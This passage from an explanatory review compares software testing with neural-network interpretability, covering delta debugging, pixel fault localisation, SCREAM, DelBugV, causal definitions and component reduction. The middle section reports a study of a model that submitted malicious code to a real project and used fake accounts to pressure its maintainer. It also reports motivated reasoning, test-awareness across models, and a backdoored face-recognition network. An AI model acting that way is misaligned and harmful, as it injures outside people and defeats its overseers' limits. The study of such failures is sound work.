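| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both simpler methods in every layer, but in the last layer most of the firings they predicted didn't happen. Foote and colleagues explain that early neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens, while later ones respond to more abstract ideas that many different words can express. A list of exact tokens from ten texts can't cover all those words.

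For example, one neuron's graph contained a wide variety of apparently unrelated tokens, each of which belonged to a repeated sequence, such as *ab … ab*. The researchers recognised this rule, but the graph can't represent it because it has no equivalent of DDSet's shared names. The graph would therefore miss a repeated sequence that wasn't in the examples used to build it.

The scores may also be too high for ordinary text, because all the test texts came from the 20 that activated the neuron most. Foote and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a neuron can appear to represent different concepts in different datasets. They also chose a model designed to have more interpretable neurons, and expect the method to capture less of what neurons do in larger models.

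Other researchers have used GPT-4 to describe neurons in words and to predict activations from the descriptions. A description can express an abstract idea that a list of tokens can't. Foote and colleagues argue that a program can search and compare graphs more easily than descriptions.

### Changing one factor in the full input

A rule that holds for short or generated inputs may not explain the original case. A researcher can check this by returning to the full input and changing only the suspected factor, as with the *Broncos* question.

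The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used this approach to investigate a much longer input. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project in July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

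In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated parts of the test. An obvious explanation for the attack is that the model had wrongly concluded that nobody real would be affected. If so, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to test this. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. They averaged the results over random selections of these statements, so the findings don't depend on any one statement's wording. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

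Once about four statements of evidence had been added, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The instruction is a useful control because it stopped the attack in the other 22 runs, which shows that the model could act on information in the summary. The evidence about the maintainer had no such effect, which counts strongly against the idea that the model attacked only because it lacked this information. The model's statements about simulation may still have played a part. As with *superb* and *delightful*, changing one factor may have no effect because another is enough by itself. The model may also have dismissed the evidence while working on the task, even though it accepted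 it when asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation of this last kind, which they call motivated reasoning. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers suspect that training had favoured completing the task, but they knew too little about the training to test this.

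To test whether the incident was a one-off, they used 100 different simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for four other models. So the behaviour isn't specific to one situation or one company's models, although all the exercises were about hacking.

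A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would stay within the limits they had been given. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the models didn't recognise as tests.

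## Whether testing and interpretability are doing the same thing

The researchers who replayed the Mythos 5 attack were investigating a failure, as testers do, but they also wanted to know the model's reason for it, as interpretability researchers do. If these aims are the same, lessons from one field should apply to the other. If the fields share only a search procedure, a reduced input may be enough to answer a tester's question but not an interpretability researcher's.

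One reason to think they are doing the same thing is that the procedure carries over from testing to interpretability almost unchanged. To use ddmin on a model's predictions, Suneja and colleagues mainly had to change the interestingness test.

Testers have also long explained normal outputs. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, from 2000, describes STRIPE, a prototype that runs ddmin on the statements a program executes instead of on its input. The example program adds and multiplies the whole numbers from 0 to 5, and correctly prints a sum of 15 and a product of 0. After 176 partial runs, STRIPE had removed several statements, including the one that sets the product to 1 at the start. That statement makes no difference here because the program multiplies by 0. It would matter for the numbers from 1 to 5, so the result explains this run but not the program in general.

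### Scoring pixels like lines of code

Testers often look for a fault by running a program on many inputs and noting which statements run each time. Statistical fault localisation turns these counts into a score for each statement, which is high if the statement runs mostly when the program fails. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, score pixels in the same way. Their tool, DeepCover, has three steps:

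1. Make 2,000 copies of an image, each with a random selection of pixels masked. If a copy keeps its label, mask more pixels in the next one, and otherwise mask fewer. This produces a mix of both outcomes.
2. Score each pixel by how closely masking it goes with a change of label.
3. Start with every pixel masked and restore pixels from the highest score down until the original label returns.

One of the four scores they use is

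score = a / √((a + b)(a + c))

Here a is the number of copies in which the pixel is masked and the label changes, b the number in which the label changes although the pixel is visible, and c the number in which the pixel is masked but the label stays. (The paper's printed definitions swap masked and visible pixels, which would put the least important pixels first.)

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a man *cowboy hat* whenever his face is visible. We make six copies of the photograph, three with only the hat, the face or the wall behind him masked, and three with a different pair of these masked.

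| Part | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| face | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| wall | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

DeepCover restores the face first, and the label returns. Sun and colleagues found a real case like this, in which the network Xception correctly labelled a photograph *cowboy hat* but the explanation was the face.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DeepCover explained nearly 40% of the classifications using at most 10% of the pixels, about twice the next-best method's share. To test it against a known answer, Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda onto other photographs and kept 1,000 that two networks labelled *red panda*. DeepCover usually found the right area but not its exact outline. Its top-ranked pixels overlapped the pasted region by at least half in 76.7% of the photographs, compared with 70.7% for the next-best method. When the required overlap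 was raised to 70%, DeepCover's share fell to 9.8%, while another method, RISE, reached 25.7%.

They also tried a face-recognition network deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a small square appeared in the image, so explaining the answer and finding the fault were the same task. In 80% of cases, the top 8% of pixels overlapped the square by at least half.

DeepCover's sets may not be 1-minimal, because a pixel restored early can become unnecessary once others are restored. Its successor is ReX, the tool behind Kelly and colleagues' comparison of set sizes. ReX divides the image into four regions, masks them in every combination, and scores each region's influence on the label. It repeats this with many random divisions. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also uses ReX to find "complete" explanations, sets of pixels that are both sufficient and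 contrastive. These are usually larger than sets that are only sufficient.

### Using a network to find the bytes behind a crash

Interpretability methods have also helped testers. *Reducing Test Cases with Attention Mechanism of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced SCREAM, which trains a network to predict whether an input will crash a program. The network uses attention, a set of weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction. SCREAM uses these weights to estimate which bytes matter.

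SCREAM starts with a crashing input, changes some of its bytes at random and runs the program on the results to see which ones crash it. It trains a network on these examples, and the network gives every byte a score. SCREAM then mainly changes the bytes with middling scores, where the scores are least certain, and continues from the crashing input that least resembles the others. When the scores settle, it keeps only the highest-scoring bytes and uses a binary search to find how many are needed to cause the crash.

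In Zhang and colleagues' example, a program has room for two numbers, and the input `I1S[AAAAI2A]y2SS1SI3` crashes it by adding a third. The plain reduction loop has trouble with this input because `S[` and `]` have to be removed together. In the illustration, each `I` in front of a stored number gets a weight of 0.25, each of those numbers 0.05, the brackets about 0.02, and most of the rest 0.003.

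| Characters kept | Crash? |
|---|---|
| `I1S[I2]I3` | yes |
| `I1I2I3` | yes |
| `III` | no |

Zhang and colleagues tested SCREAM on two crashing inputs for each of 41 programs. It removed 75.4% of the input on average and took about 30 minutes. The standard tool afl-tmin removed about 30 percentage points less but was 12 minutes faster. In 70.7% of cases, SCREAM's result was as small as the smallest input the researchers could make by hand, although they did this partly by examining results from automated reduction. SCREAM performed poorly on files with checksums, which are numbers calculated from the rest of a file to detect damage, because the network couldn't learn the calculation.

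SCREAM runs the program on every reduced input before accepting it. If the attention weights are misleading, the result may be longer than necessary, but it will still crash the program. An interpretability researcher who uses attention weights to explain a model's behaviour has no such automatic check. SCREAM's success therefore shows that attention is useful for choosing which reductions to try, but it doesn't show that attention reveals what a network relies on.

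The final input may also contain bytes that weren't in the original, since SCREAM reduces the changed versions too. A tester can accept this if the crash is the same, which SCREAM checks by looking at the last few function calls before it. But this isn't acceptable to someone who wants to know which part of the original input was responsible.

### Shrinking a network to debug its verifier

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Verifiers have bugs too, and at a 2021 competition some contradicted each other or returned false counterexamples. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) debugs verifiers by shrinking the network that triggers the bug while keeping the property to prove fixed. It accepts a smaller network if the faulty verifier still returns a false counterexample or still disagrees with a second verifier.

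Deleting neurons at random would probably remove the bug, so DelBugV is designed to preserve the network's output on one counterexample. Many neurons pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. In Elsaleh and Katz's example, three such neurons receive 4, 2 and −2. DelBugV makes the first two pass on any number unchanged and sets the third permanently to zero. The layer now only multiplies and adds, so DelBugV can merge it with the next layer. The output for the counterexample stays the same, but outputs for other inputs may change.

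DelBugV reduced the networks by 96.8% on average across four verifiers. Slippage is possible here too, because after a change the faulty verifier might be right and the other one wrong, and the two would still disagree. Elsaleh and Katz consider this unlikely and suggest using several reference verifiers that have to agree.

DelBugV shows that delta debugging works on networks, but it is meant only for debugging verifiers. The reduced network may no longer do the job it was trained for. Someone repairing a verifier can accept this, because a verifier should give correct answers about any network, but it would make the result useless for understanding the original network.

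### What counts as a cause

A deeper argument that the two fields are doing the same thing is that both look for actual causes, meaning the causes of one particular event. The usual test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) defines the cause of a failure as the smallest difference between what happened and the closest situation in which the program works. Sun and colleagues loosely base their definition of an explanation on work by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

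Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives three conditions for a set of facts to be a cause of an outcome:

- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other facts as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

The last condition is a form of minimality, but it doesn't make causes the same as reduced inputs. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns down.

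| What the fire needs | Causes under Halpern's definition | 1-minimal input |
|---|---|---|
| both lightning and match | lightning is one cause, the match is another | lightning and match |
| either one | lightning and match together are one cause | lightning alone, or the match alone |

If either lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, a reducer can remove the match, see that the forest still burns, and return lightning alone. But preventing the fire would have required stopping both, so under Halpern's definition neither is a cause by itself. When the units affect the outcome directly, as here, Halpern's causes are the subset-minimal contrastive sets, whereas a reducer finds a sufficient set. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists "unambiguity" among the assumptions of delta debugging. Unambiguity means that two separate sets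 don't each cause the failure independently, which is false here because lightning and the match can each start the fire.

A 1-minimal input can even leave out the cause. In the earlier example of a program that fails on unclosed tags, ddmin reduces `<A></A><B>` to `<A>`. Deleting `<B>` from the original would have prevented the failure, but deleting `<A>` would not, so `<B>` is the cause under Halpern's definition.

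Another of Halpern's examples shows why testing inputs and outputs is sometimes not enough. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so the simple test doesn't identify her throw as a cause. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, which makes her throw the cause. A reducer that removes her throw first ends with Billy's, although his rock didn't hit the bottle when both of them threw. Avoiding this mistake requires information about what happened between the throws and the breakage.

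Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, connect causes with sufficient sets. They require an explanation to guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration, to include at least part of an actual cause, and to contain nothing unnecessary. They prove that, under certain assumptions, any set that meets the first and third requirements also meets the second. One assumption is that the units don't influence each other, which is reasonable for the pixels of a finished image.

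The result also depends on the set of situations considered. If it includes every possible value of the other pixels, the first requirement is the strict sufficiency that verifiers prove. An ordinary reducer checks far fewer situations. Testing and interpretability are both based on ideas about causation, but a single reduction covers only part of what the definitions require.

### A fault or a reason

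The argument that testing and interpretability differ is about what people want from the result. Zeller points out that a cause need not be an error. If a computer catches a virus from an email, the virus code caused the infection, but an email may legitimately contain any text. Zeller writes that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", because a tester needs a definition of what is correct to call something an error.

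| | Testing | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | find and fix a fault | learn what an answer depends on |
| Source of the test | a specification, a crash or a second program | usually the model's own answer |
| Valid inputs | anything the program should handle | usually inputs like those the model meets in use |
| Cost of slippage | wasted time, or a different but real bug | a wrong explanation of the original answer |
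| Use of the result | repair the program and check the repair | support or reject a claim about the model |

The row on valid inputs shows why strange results are a bigger problem for interpretability than for software testing. A browser shouldn't crash on a web page that consists only of `<SELECT>`, even though nobody would publish one. When a model answers the question "did", there is no correct answer to compare with, and by the training-distribution objection, its response may show little about how it treats real questions.

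Testers also have a better way to check their conclusions. A programmer can change the suspected code and see whether the failure disappears. As Zeller writes, "the proof of the error is in the fix." Interpretability researchers can't do this when the model's answer was right, because there is nothing to fix. The nearest equivalent is to change the suspected factor in the full input, but researchers often don't do this after finding a reduced input.

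This distinction doesn't exactly match the boundary between the two fields, though. DDOR treats a needless refusal as a fault, finds the words that trigger it and tests a repair. A vulnerability detector that flags a harmless program has made a mistake, whatever the researcher's reason for studying it. A tester who uses a short input to explain why a customer's much longer file crashed a program faces the same problem as an interpretability researcher, because the two inputs may cause the crash for different reasons.

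The evidence needed depends more on the claim than on the field. One repeatable run and a specification are enough to show that an input breaks a program. To explain why the original input produced its result, a tester or researcher also needs evidence that the reduced input produced its result in the same way.

### Reducing the model instead of the input

Looking inside the model seems a natural way to get that evidence. DD-CAM does this for image classifiers by removing internal units. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) looks inside language models to find how few components can produce the same next token.

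A component here is either a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. (An attention head is a part of the model that brings in information from other positions in the text.) Oskin keeps a chosen set of components at the position where the model makes its prediction, sets all the others at that position to zero, and lets the remaining ones recompute their values. The set is sufficient if the model's most probable next token stays the same. The search works as follows:

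1. **Start.** Rank the components by how much they directly raise the token's score, and take the shortest list from the top whose removal changes the prediction.
2. **Repair.** If these components can't produce the token alone, find the one that has lost the most output and restore the components that supply it. Repeat until the token returns.
3. **Cut.** Remove components as long as the token survives, and stop when no single one can go.

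The result is 1-minimal, and Oskin treats its size as an upper bound on the smallest possible set. He ran the search on six models he had trained and twelve from other developers. The median size ranged from 2 to 21 components. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Predictions tried | Sets found | Median size | Same number of top contributors is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 150 | 115 | 8 | 7% |
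| Oskin's model with the largest sets | 150 | 101 | 21 | 1% |
| GPT-2 | 150 | 131 | 6 | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 150 | 60 | 6 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 47 | 2 | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 | 32 | 2 | 22% |

The main model has 46,080 components. Random sets of the same size never produced the token in any model, so the sets are not small simply because the test is too easy. Oskin also excluded predictions that the model got right with no components kept, which were 12% of the sample for his main model.

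But the two components in Mistral 7B do not produce the behaviour alone, because the prompt, the model's weights and the computation at every other position stay the same. An attention channel in the set can therefore bring in information that thousands of components have already processed elsewhere in the text. When Oskin traces the main contributors' inputs back through the layers, he reaches between 1% and 3% of each model's components, or about 11,000 in Mistral 7B.

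The token's probability can also change, because the token only has to stay more likely than any other, as in a test that preserves a classifier's label but not its confidence. Oskin chose predictions that the full model gave a probability of at least 0.3, so the sample doesn't represent its less certain answers. The medians also leave out every prediction for which the search failed, which was 60% of the sample for Llama 3.2 1B and nearly half for Qwen 2.5 7B. Those predictions may well need larger sets.

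Oskin has a fairly good answer to the objection that zeros are unnatural. On his main model, he replaced the missing components with a rough estimate of their usual combined effect, calculated from the state that enters each layer. The sets found with a simpler search had a median of 18 components with this replacement and 16 with zeros. Zeroing therefore doesn't explain why the sets are small, at least in this model.

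The sets are often not unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, the search succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size. About a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common, so either set was enough alone.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem of Billy's rock either. When Oskin deleted the top contributors from his main model, the token's score fell by only about half of what they had contributed, because the remaining components changed their output and made up the difference. A component in a sufficient set may likewise do something in the reduced model that it didn't do in the full one. A researcher could check this by comparing each component's output in the two runs.
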